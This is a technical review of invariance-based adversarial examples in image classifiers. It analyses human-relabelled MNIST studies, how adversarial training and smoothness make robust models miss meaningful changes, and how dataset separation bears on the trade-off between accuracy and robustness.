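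This closely resembles the search for the smallest change that alters the label, but with the classifier f in place of the human oracle O. An imperceptible adversarial change can satisfy it, so researchers also require the new image to look like a real member of class y₁.

Generative models are one way to meet that requirement. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) attacks a classifier and passes the result through a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise step by step. This turns meaningless noise into a visible, realistic change, even when the classifier isn't robust. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026), a user switches named concepts on or off and the model makes small changes to the relevant parts of the picture. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual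 Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) is closer to the l_0 attack on digits because it swaps in regions from a picture of another class until the classifier changes its answer. All of these methods use the classifier's answer, not a person's, to decide when the class has changed.

CounterFlow resembles the MNIST attack even more. During training, it pairs each image with a similar one from another class, measuring similarity with a neural network's compressed description of the images instead of their pixels. It learns to move an image towards its partner, and an extra term in the loss rewards changes that make the classifier choose the new class. After training, it can edit a new image in 40 small steps without searching the training set. In the examples Sevellec and colleagues show, an edited digit keeps the slant and stroke thickness of the original.

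The classifier assigned 99.6% of the edited MNIST images and all of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the intended class. But the researchers had used the same classifier to train the method, and they report no labels from people. In most of the sequences they show, the classifier's label changes early, and later steps make the image look more like the new class. The step at which the label changes is therefore a poor guide to when people would relabel the image.

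CounterFlow also sets no l_p budget. Sevellec and colleagues measure closeness to the source by comparing whole collections of images rather than each edited image with its original. An edit that fully erases a white stroke changes those pixels by 1, which exceeds an l_infinity budget of 0.4. To use such edits in an invariance-based attack, someone would have to reduce the changes to fit the budget and then ask people what they see.

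In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate digits on the border between two classes, for example by steering an image so that one classifier would call it a 3 and another a 7. After exclusions, the data contained 116,715 judgements of 19,943 images by 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits, though people often strongly favoured one of them. A companion study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), did the same for facial expressions, with 66 people and 1,678 images. These results show that a classifier-guided diffusion model can produce images on which people disagree. But Wei and colleagues generated new digits instead of editing existing ones, so there is no original image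 to measure a budget from.

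## Do robust models miss these changes more often than ordinary ones?

The human study gave Tramèr and colleagues three sets of MNIST images that people had relabelled: 55 from the l_0 attack, 21 from the l_infinity attack at a budget of 0.3, and 37 from the same attack at 0.4. They ran six classifiers on each set and measured agreement with humans, the share of images to which a classifier gives the new human label. Agreement is 100% for a model that follows every change and 0% for one that always keeps its answer for the original digit.

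### Six models on the same images

One of the six is an ordinary network with no defence, a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image classifier). Two come from Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD to train one against l_infinity changes of up to 0.3 and the other against l_2 changes. The other three are defences of different kinds:

- l_0 Sparse, by Mitali Bafna and colleagues, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns and recovers the strongest ones, using a method that tolerates errors in a few pixels.
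- ABS (analysis by synthesis), by Lukas Schott and colleagues, learns a separate generative model of each digit and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image.
- Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel fully black or fully white, with the cut-off at 0.5.

| Model | Unaltered digits | l_0 | l_infinity, 0.3 | l_infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
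| l_infinity-PGD | 99% | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| l_2-PGD | 99% | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| l_0 Sparse | 99% | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS | 99% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

An asterisk means the images lie outside the range of changes the defence was built to resist. Mądry and colleagues trained the l_infinity-PGD network for changes of up to 0.3, for instance, so its errors at 0.4 don't refute any claim about its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues say the marked figures should not count as attacks on those defences. The figures still show whether a model responds to a change that people see.

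The undefended network agrees with people most often on all three sets of altered images, although all six models do equally well on unaltered digits. But it still misses two-thirds of the changes at 0.3 and nearly half at 0.4. A robust model's failure on one of these images is therefore weak evidence that its defence caused the failure.

Some misses in the table may not be invariance-based errors. If an 8 is altered so that people read it as a 3, and a model classifies it as a 5, the 2020 table counts a miss even though the model's output changed. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues state that a model that was wrong always gave the original label, but the 2020 caption states only that it failed to give the new one.

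Every model does worse on the 0.3 images, even though they are closer to the originals. The table includes only images that people relabelled, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that among these, a smaller change is less likely to alter a model's answer. The smaller budget produces fewer relabelled images than the larger one, but they are harder for the models.

Binary-ABS has the lowest agreement, 0.4, mostly because it uses a cut-off to turn every pixel black or white before classifying the image. A white stroke that fades to 0.6 becomes white again, and a black background pixel that brightens to 0.4 becomes black again. Only pixels that were already grey can cross the cut-off, so the classifier often receives exactly the same image as before. Jacobsen and colleagues show that a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4 can become identical after thresholding. This is a clear example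 of a robust model that misses real changes, but it is not evidence about adversarial training, because only the two PGD networks in the table were trained that way.

### Agreement beside robust accuracy

At a perturbation budget of 0.4, Binary-ABS does well on the usual measure, with 60% robust accuracy, but it matches the human labels on only 8% of the relabelled images.

The two scores conflict because robust accuracy counts a model as wrong when it follows a change in the human label. At a budget of 0.4, people relabelled 88% of the hand-edited digits, so a classifier that always agrees with people can't have a true robust accuracy above about 12%. At 0.3, people relabelled 26%, so the limit is about 74%.

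The limits are rough because they rest on about 50 digits at each budget. Their 95% intervals reach as high as 24% at a budget of 0.4 and 85% at 0.3. Binary-ABS's 60% is well above the first limit, and the l_infinity-PGD network's 92% is above the second. But both scores come from attacks, which can miss images that would have changed the model's answer. Even a perfect classifier might score above its limit if the attack missed the images that people relabel, so the comparison is strict only for a score that comes with a proof.

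### What happens as the training budget grows

The six models differ in much more than robustness. ABS, for example, works quite differently from a ResNet-18. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the architecture Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, and varied the budget. Each network made ten passes through the training data, and the attacker had only a third of the full budget in the first pass, which helped stabilize training.

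The l_infinity budgets ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers used l_1 in place of l_0, with budgets from 0 to 15, because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient for PGD. They then tested each network on the l_infinity or l_0 images from the earlier experiment.

Under both norms, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with humans less often. The one exception was the network trained at an l_infinity budget of 0.4, which agreed with humans slightly more often than the other robust networks, though the difference was not statistically significant.

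Even networks trained to resist only l_infinity changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than undefended networks did. A budget of 0.1 lets a white stroke fade only to 0.9 and a new stroke brighten only to 0.1, so it is almost certainly too small to change an ordinary digit's label. The argument from misaligned distances does not settle whether training at such a safe budget does any harm. In this experiment it did, on images at least three times as far from the original as the training budget.

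The l_0 half of the experiment supports the same conclusion. The l_0 attack shifts every pixel it changes by more than 1/2. The median image has 25 changed pixels, so its total l_1 change is more than 12.5 and may well exceed even the largest training budget of 15.

Excessive invariance extends beyond the budget used in training. A network trained at 0.2 missed more of the changes at 0.3 and 0.4 than an undefended network did. But robustness falls sharply just past the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 has 92% accuracy under PGD at 0.3 and only 7% at 0.4.

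So at 0.4, the l_infinity-PGD network is both too sensitive and too invariant. PGD nearly always finds a change that makes the network misclassify the image, yet when people see the digit change, the network's prediction changes with it only 16% of the time. Both can be true because the two attacks move the image in different directions. PGD searches for the changes the network is most sensitive to, while the invariance attack moves the image towards a particular digit of another class. The experiment doesn't explain why adversarial training would make a network less sensitive in that second direction.

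This series of networks is better evidence than the table is that adversarial training causes the failure, because the architecture stays the same and agreement falls as the budget rises. But all the networks were tested on the same small sets of images, so training more networks would make the shape of the curve clearer without making the images more representative.

### A model that provably keeps the wrong answer

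The certified model by Zhang and colleagues gives the clearest result. Its certified accuracy at an l_infinity budget of 0.4 is at least 87%. Zhang and colleagues also attacked their models with 200 steps of PGD, which caused errors on about 10% of digits. The model's true robust accuracy, by the usual definition, is therefore between 87% and 91%.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the model on all 100 images their algorithm made at 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. The model gave 96 of them their original label. Its agreement with people was 63% on these images (60% in the paper's introduction) and 12% on the 50 images made by hand.

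People relabelled 37 of the algorithm's 100 images and 88% of the hand-made ones. A model that was right about every original digit and never changed its answer would agree with people on 63% of the first set and 12% of the second. The certified model's scores are the same. So the model behaved much the same on both sets, and its score fell from 63% to 12% because the hand-made changes altered the human label more often than the algorithm's did.

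The published totals also show how few real changes the model can have followed. Let a be the number of unrelabelled images on which it left the original label, and b the number of relabelled images on which it gave the new human label. Then

$$63 - a + b = \text{number of images on which model and people agree},\qquad a+b\le 4,$$

because it left the original label on only four images. If the agreement is 63, a and b are equal, so b is at most 2. If it is 60, a is three more than b, so b must be 0. The model therefore followed at most 2 of the 37 changes, or 5%, assuming that every image counts either as relabelled or as keeping its original label. The undefended network followed 51%.

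Most of these misses were predictable without running the model. If certified digits are as common among the 37 originals as in the whole test set, about 32 of the 37 altered images come from certified digits, and the proof guarantees that the model gives those images their old labels. The model scores 12% because it keeps old labels that people have changed, not because it guesses at random, although Tramèr and colleagues describe the score as no better than chance, which is 10% for ten digits.

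Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct. But no calculation on the network could guarantee that the original label is right throughout the ball, because that depends on how people would label the images. The certified accuracy of 87% is also far above the limit of about 12% for a perfect classifier, and the comparison is strict because no attack is involved. At this budget, a model can reach 87% only if, for most test digits, it disagrees with people on some nearby image.

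Reporting the certificate at a smaller budget wouldn't change how the model behaves, so making it respond to more changes would require different training. Zhang and colleagues report a verified error of 7.02% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, for a network trained at 0.4. The same network has a verified error of 12.59% at 0.4, so its prediction still stays the same within that distance of most digits.

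### How much can so few images show?

The percentages in the table stand for small numbers of images. At 0.3, the undefended network's 33% is 7 of 21 images, and the l_infinity-PGD network's 0% is none of 21. At 0.4, the undefended network's 51% is 19 of 37, l_infinity-PGD's 16% is 6 and Binary-ABS's 8% is 3. (ABS's 18% at 0.4 doesn't match any whole number of images. Seven of 37 is 18.9%, so someone probably rounded it down.)

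Taken separately, 7 of 21 has a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 57%, and 0 of 21 has one of 0% to 16%. The intervals overlap slightly. But the two networks classified the same images, so it makes more sense to compare them image by image. The l_infinity-PGD network got none right, so the two networks differ in accuracy on exactly seven images, and on all seven the undefended network was right. If neither were better than the other, each of these images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all seven would favour the same network is

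$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{64}\approx 1.6\%.$$

The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 11 to 55 percentage points.

For the other comparisons, the totals don't reveal how often two models were right about the same images, but one can assume the overlap that most weakens the evidence for a difference:

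| Images | Undefended agrees on | Robust model agrees on | Chance of so uneven a split, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 (55) | 44 | l_0 Sparse: 21 | 0.08% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 (21) | 7 | l_infinity-PGD: 0 | 1.6% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 (37) | 19 | l_infinity-PGD: 6 | 1.5% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 (37) | 19 | Binary-ABS: 3 | 0.09% |

So the undefended ResNet-18 very probably follows more of these changes than the robust models in the table. But the researchers made all three sets from the same 100 test digits, so the rows aren't independent confirmations.

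These calculations leave out the uncertainty in the human labels. Under the 70% rule, people may have relabelled only 14 of the l_infinity images at 0.3, not 21. If the other seven were the seven that the undefended network got right, there would be no gap on the clear cases. Tramèr and colleagues published the images and the human labels along with their code, so other researchers can check this.

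The choice of undefended network matters even more. The 2019 and 2020 versions report different agreement for it, and for some of the defences:

| Model | l_0, 2019 | l_0, 2020 | l_infinity 0.3, 2019 | l_infinity 0.3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| l_infinity-PGD | 56% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| l_2-PGD | 27% | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| l_0 Sparse | 38% | 38% | 0% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 58% | 0% | 14% |
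| Binary-ABS | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

In the 2019 l_infinity data, robust models did no worse than the undefended network, which also missed every change. On the l_0 images, l_infinity-PGD and ABS did slightly better than the undefended network, while the other three defences did worse. Jacobsen and colleagues nevertheless concluded in their abstract that networks trained for robustness are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Their table supports this for the l_2-PGD network on l_0 images, but not for the l_infinity-PGD network on either set of images.

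On the l_0 images, only the undefended network's score changed, which suggests that the researchers kept the same images and swapped the baseline. The 2020 paper identifies its baseline as a ResNet-18, while the 2019 version calls its own only a "baseline". But a new baseline can't explain why ABS went from 0% to 14% on the l_infinity images and l_0 Sparse from 0% to 19%, so something else about the l_infinity test must have changed too.

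The text of the 2020 paper also gives a range of 57% to 80% for "baseline classifiers" on the l_0 images, although its table contains only one. Two ordinary networks can apparently differ by more than 20 points on these images, about as much as the ResNet-18 differs from the l_infinity-PGD network, which scored 56%. The table alone therefore can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of architecture, which is another reason to give more weight to the series of networks with a single architecture.

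A later experiment supports that series. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* also kept the architecture fixed and found that agreement fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after PGD training. But it reused the hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues' study, so it checks the result on newly trained networks but not on new images.

A larger human study of a newer robust model doesn't fill that gap. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group each classified 2,629 CIFAR-10 photographs in both original and attacked form. Because the study included only attacks that fooled the model, it can show whether an attack also changed the human label, but not how often the model keeps its old answer when people change theirs.

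## How does adversarial training make a model too smooth?

When researchers trained the same MNIST network with larger budgets, it agreed with people less often. One reason may be that the training objective fits the original label to the worst image PGD finds, whatever that image looks like. Suppose the ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, and the network, partway through training, correctly calls it a 5. That answer has a high loss against the label 3, so PGD is likely to find the image. The next update then makes the network less likely to call it a 5.

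Early in training, PGD will mostly find images that still look like a 3 but that the network misclassifies. As training removes those mistakes, more of the remaining high-loss images are ones that people would no longer call a 3.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, point out that the standard method also fits "one-hot" labels, which give the original class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A digit at the edge of the ball gets the same target as the clean digit at the centre, even though people might hesitate over how to classify it. Wu and colleagues argue that such overconfident targets make the network generalise worse.

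This explanation works only if the ball contains images that people would relabel. Networks trained at l_infinity budgets below 0.1 also agreed with people less often, although balls that small contain hardly any such images. Training must therefore have changed their answers outside the ball. Smoothness could explain this change, but researchers use the word for several different properties.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

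Let g(x) be the score margin, the network's score for the original class minus its highest score for any other class. The network gives the original class as its answer as long as g(x) is above 0. For any two images x′ and x″ in a region, the three properties are:

| Meaning of "smooth" | Condition |
|---|---|
| Constant answer | g(x′) > 0 throughout the region |
| Small local Lipschitz constant, L | \|g(x′) − g(x″)\| ≤ L‖x′ − x″‖, with L small |
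| Slowly varying gradient | ‖∇g(x′) − ∇g(x″)‖ ≤ M‖x′ − x″‖, with M small |

The Lipschitz constant L limits how steep the score margin can be. M limits how quickly the steepness and its direction can change.

A model can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose an image has a single pixel x between 0 and 1. If g(x) = 20 − 10x, the slope is steep but the answer never changes, because g stays at 10 or more. If g(x) = 0.1 − 0.2x, the slope is gentle but the answer changes at x = 0.5. If g(x) = 1 + 0.001 sin(1000x), the answer is constant and the slope never exceeds 1, but the gradient swings between 1 and −1 whenever x moves by about 0.003.

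A model can miss a change visible to people only if its answer stays constant. A low slope matters because it can force the answer to stay constant.

### From a low slope to a constant answer

Suppose the score margin at the original image is g and its slope nowhere exceeds L. Moving a distance r can then lower the margin by at most Lr, so

$$g(x')\;\ge\; g-L\,\|x'-x\|\;>\;0\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \|x'-x\|<\frac{g}{L}.$$

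With a margin of g = 4 and L = 10, the network's answer is constant out to a distance of 0.4. To guarantee a distance of 0.8 at the same margin, L has to fall to 5. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten makes it more confident but doesn't increase the guaranteed distance, because g and L both grow tenfold.

The same inequality shows when a low slope does harm. If the human label of an image x changes at distance ε*(x), a network can match that change only if its score margin falls from g to 0 within that distance, so its slope must reach at least g/ε*(x) somewhere on the way. For the 3 that became a 5 at an l_2 distance of at most 4.5, a margin of 4 requires a slope of at least 0.89. A network whose slope stays below that between the two images classifies both as a 3.

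This could explain why even a small training budget affects images beyond it. If training with a budget of 0.1 leaves a network with a margin of g = 4 and a slope of at most L = 10, and the slope stays that low outside the ball, the network's answer can't change within a distance of 0.4. But training doesn't control the slope outside the ball, and robust accuracy collapses just past the training budget, which shows that the margin can drop steeply in some directions.

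*MMA Training* (2018), which proposes a defence with a separate radius for each image, notes that many earlier defences limited the Lipschitz constant to increase the distance to the nearest image that the model classifies differently. It adds that a limit imposed only at the training images often does not hold in the region around them.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on slope

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, show that for small budgets, adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on slope. They replace the loss near each training image with a straight-line approximation. The worst change within the budget then has an exact solution:

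$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\mathrm{loss}(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second grows with the budget and with the slope of the loss. Suppose the gradient for a three-pixel image is (3, 0, −4) and the budget is 0.1. An l_infinity attacker can change every pixel by 0.1, so the penalty is the budget times the sum of the absolute slopes, 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Under l_2 it is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and under l_1 it is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Helland and VanHoudnos conclude that l_infinity training has the strongest smoothing effect. That holds for equal budgets, but an l_infinity budget of 0.1 allows much larger changes overall than an l_2 budget of 0.1.

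The penalty depends on how steep the loss is, regardless of whether a person would consider the change in the image meaningful. A slope that lets the network tell a 3 from a 5 adds as much to the penalty as an equal slope that makes it react to background specks. The first term counteracts this because the network must still tell real 3s from real 5s, but that term applies only at the training images.

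The approximation is reliable only for small changes, so it is of little use for MNIST budgets of 0.3 or 0.4. A network can also shrink the penalty without becoming more robust, simply by scaling up its scores. In a two-class problem with the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−g)), the loss gradient at g = 1 is 0.27 times the slope of g. If the network multiplies its scores by ten, the loss gradient falls to about 0.0005 times the original slope. The penalty almost vanishes, but the network still changes its answer at exactly the same images. PGD can still find those images, so full adversarial training doesn't have this flaw. Helland and VanHoudnos also class defensive distillation, an early method that trains a network on another network's softened outputs, as a way of smoothing a model, but other researchers had already shown that it doesn't stop attacks.

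TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training from 2019, contains an explicit smoothing term:

$$\mathrm{loss}\big(y, f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities. The second term compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original, so it favours giving both the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. According to Helland and VanHoudnos, a two-class TRADES model approaches the most accurate possible classifier as β goes to 0. As β grows without limit, they find that it approaches a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. *Bridged Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the first term as increasing the margin on clean images and the second as making the model smooth. Together the two terms raise g and lower L, which increases the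 distance g/L over which the answer is constant.

Smoothed networks still respond to some of the features people see, so their gradients can guide changes to photographs. In Helland and VanHoudnos's example, a bird comes to look like a ship only gradually, as the perturbation budget grows, and they give no count of how people labelled the pictures.

### Constant answers without steady gradients

Neither the slope penalty nor TRADES directly limits how quickly the gradient varies. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied this through saliency maps, pictures that use the gradient to show which pixels affect a classifier's score most. For a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), they prove that

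$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The limit depends on H″, the curvature of the function that turns the weighted sum into a score. A model can give the same answer for two nearby images even when their saliency maps differ a lot.

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under random noise, but worsened their relative output stability, which compares how much a map changes with how much the class scores change (lower is better). The value rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Part of this rise may only reflect steadier scores, because the measure goes up when the scores change less and the maps change as much as before. Blurring the network's internal features during training brought the Fashion-MNIST value down to 11.77 and lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage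 point. On CIFAR-10 the blur made almost no difference. These measurements don't test whether a network kept its prediction when an image changed enough for people to relabel it.

### What simple models show

Lower sensitivity doesn't have to mean more invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues use a linear model to show this. The model multiplies the image x by a matrix A to get its class scores. The largest singular value of A is the most that a change of l_2 length 1 can move the scores, and the smallest is the least. Take two pixels, two scores and

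$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing the first pixel by 0.1 moves the scores by 1, and changing the second by 0.1 moves them by 0.1. Lowering the first pixel's factor from 10 to 2 makes the model much less sensitive without affecting its response to the second pixel. Lowering the second pixel's factor from 1 to 0 makes the model ignore that pixel but leaves it as sensitive to the first as before.

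Some invariance is unavoidable. A linear model that turns 784 pixels into ten scores has at least 774 independent directions in which an image can change without affecting any score. This is harmless unless the change turns one digit into another. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which gives every image the same output and so has a slope of 0 in every direction. Jacobsen and colleagues use this case to argue that researchers should track accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

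In some designs, sensitivity to attacks and the ability to tell classes apart do fall together. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, compares two ways of turning a network's features, its internal description of an image, into an answer. The usual final layer multiplies the features by a reference vector for each class. The alternative picks the class whose average features are nearest in l_2 distance. Wang proves that the usual layer's score changes by at least as large a fraction as the distance does if

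$$\frac{|\cos\theta_c|}{|\sin\theta_d|}\le|\cos\gamma|,$$

where θ_c and θ_d are the angles between the features and the class's reference vector in the two designs, and γ is the angle between the change in the features and the usual layer's reference vector. For a standard ImageNet network, the average angles to the correct class were 66.8° and 74.3°. The left side is then about 0.41, so the condition holds for any change within about 66° of the reference vector or its opposite.

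On CIFAR-10, the distance-based network kept high accuracy under small attacks that made the usual network's accuracy collapse, though neither had adversarial training. But the distance also responds less to real differences between classes. Wang points to an earlier classifier of this type whose accuracy fell severely on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This is evidence of lost accuracy linked to the choice of final layer, so it doesn't show that adversarial training has the same effect.

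Jacobsen and colleagues' binarised MNIST model, which uses the same black-or-white cut-off as Binary-ABS, keeps its answer constant under most small changes, although its slope is not low everywhere. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so the cut-off removes most small changes and reduces accuracy only slightly. But when a grey pixel moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the network's input jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change can have a large effect.

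### One flaw, two kinds of failure

In another example from Jacobsen and colleagues, the data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to say which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier measures the point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15. Their classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It computes the length of the vector formed by the other 490 and compares it with a cut-off, b, halfway between the largest such length among training points on the inner sphere and the smallest among those on the outer sphere.

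On ordinary data this hardly matters. The 10 ignored coordinates contain about 2% of a typical point's squared length, so the classifier measures about 0.99 for inner points and 1.29 for outer ones. It gets nearly 100% of test points right. An attacker who can change the ignored coordinates can fool it in two ways:

| Starting point | Change | True class | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sphere | keep the 490 coordinates and stretch the other 10 until the total length is 1.3 | changes to outer | stays inner |
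| Outer sphere | shrink the 490 coordinates to below b and stretch the other 10 to keep the total length at 1.3 | stays outer | changes to inner |

Changing the inner point produces an invariance-based example, and changing the outer point produces a sensitivity-based one. Both examples are outer points with an unusually large part of their length in the ignored coordinates. For a typical inner point, the change has an l_2 size of about 0.70.

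The attacks don't work the other way round. Any point on the inner sphere measures at most 1, which is below b, so the classifier always labels it inner. Moving a point around the inner sphere therefore can't cause an error, and the label correctly changes when an outer point moves to the inner sphere. Someone who tested only inner points with sensitivity attacks, or only outer points with invariance attacks, would find no errors.

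The classifier even responds correctly to the shortest change from one class to the other. Moving an inner point straight outwards by 0.3 puts it on the outer sphere and raises its measured length to about 1.29, so the classifier changes its answer. The l_infinity-PGD network on MNIST was likewise sensitive in some directions and too invariant in others. But the spheres don't show that robustness training causes invariance, because this classifier had no such training and including the 10 missing coordinates would remove both failures.

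### Does training go further than the budget requires?

Real networks give the same answer on the relabelled MNIST digits even where the human labels change. Other researchers have separately measured how far an image can move in a given direction before the network changes its answer, which they also call the margin, but they did not ask people to relabel the images.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured the distance to the decision boundary, or margin, for patterns ranging from broad shapes (low frequency) to fine detail (high frequency). Adversarial training under l_2 greatly increased the margin for fine detail, even though an ordinary network's margin for those patterns was already much larger than the changes used in training. The increase therefore clearly exceeded what the training budget required. It may still be harmless,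 because people rarely rely on such fine patterns to name an object.

*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found an "unwarranted increase in the margin" along some of the directions that attacks exploit, and concluded that it reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also found an excessive increase and attributes the lost accuracy partly to it. When Bhusal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5% while raising robust accuracy from 4.8% to 54.3%.

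To reduce the excess margin, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli add "helper" examples whose labels differ from that of the original image. They first train an ordinary network, which supplies these labels, and then train the robust network on the helpers alongside the usual images. The helpers give the robust network a reason to change its answer sooner along the attacked directions. In the notes to their code, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, they report these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

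| l_infinity budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| 12/255 | 79.30% | 33.47% |

Even with helper examples, the larger budget lowers ordinary accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that their method notably improves accuracy over existing defences without giving up robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022) also used helper examples to raise ordinary accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*.

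If a network can become more accurate without losing robustness, some of its lost accuracy wasn't necessary for robustness at that perturbation budget. But the helper labels come from an ordinary network, which often changes its answer when people see no difference. Training on these labels can reduce the margin without making the network agree more with human labels.

Excess margin may not be the only cause of the lost accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that one-hot labels may be wrong for images near the border between two classes, because no single class fits the whole ball around such an image with high confidence. A network may then memorise these images and learn a more complicated border. A model can therefore be constant within each ball and still have a border that twists around the balls and is far from smooth in the everyday sense. *Robust Alignment*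 says that how training should treat images near the border is still an open question.

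## Why do overly smooth models still score well on test data?

The robust MNIST models that Tramèr and colleagues tested classify 99% of unaltered digits correctly, even though they miss many of the changes people see and so mislabel many images close to those digits. An explanation has to show both how such a model can fit its training images at all and why the fit carries over to new images.

### Fitting the training images

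Suppose a network must give the original label to every image within ε of each training image. Two training images from different classes make this impossible only if some third image lies within ε of both, because the network would have to give that image two labels. Under l_infinity, the image halfway between them is half their distance from each, so such an image exists exactly when the two are at most 2ε apart. Tramèr and colleagues require only that no two training images from different classes lie within ε of each other, which is necessary but not sufficient. If ε is 0.3, two images 0.5 apart would meet their condition, although the halfway image is only 0.25 from each.

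In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet photographs, grouped into nine broad classes). For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest l_infinity distances. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images, which is the budget at which the balls around them begin to touch.

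| Dataset | Budget used by Yang and colleagues | Training to training | Test to training | Balls touch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

They first removed a few images from the last two datasets, such as a house number that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. Such cases also seem rare in other datasets. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 8 duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 ImageNet images and none in CIFAR-10.

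At a budget of 0.3, no two MNIST training digits conflict. At 0.4 a few do, because the closest pair with different labels is less than 0.8 apart. But the average training digit is 0.990 from the nearest digit with another label. Distances cannot exceed 1, so at most about 5% of the digits can have a differently labelled neighbour within 0.8. A network can therefore be constant within 0.4 of nearly every training digit and still fit the labels.

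The distances are large because MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white. A single pixel that is white in one digit and black in another puts the two digits at a distance of 1. The images that people relabelled at 0.4 contain strokes with pixel values of 0.6 and 0.4, shades that appear in MNIST only at the edges of strokes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of digits prepared in the same way (centred, straightened and nearly binary) might not contain such images.

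### Does separation make smoothness harmless?

Yang and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the distances. They call a dataset r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and they prove that a classifier then exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It gives each class i the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\,\text{nearest image of class } i)$$

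and chooses the class with the lowest score. An image from the dataset is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the answer stays the same. The scores are also smooth, because none can change faster than 1/r per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

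Their experiments partly support the premise that smooth models score well on test data, which holds much better for MNIST than for photographs. They estimated how steeply each network's output changes near test images (a lower value means a smoother network). On MNIST, their larger network scored 99.51% with ordinary training, at a steepness of 23.06, and 99.59% with the strongest TRADES setting, at a steepness of 1.36. On CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs, adversarial training lowered the steepness from 426 to 26, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.5%.

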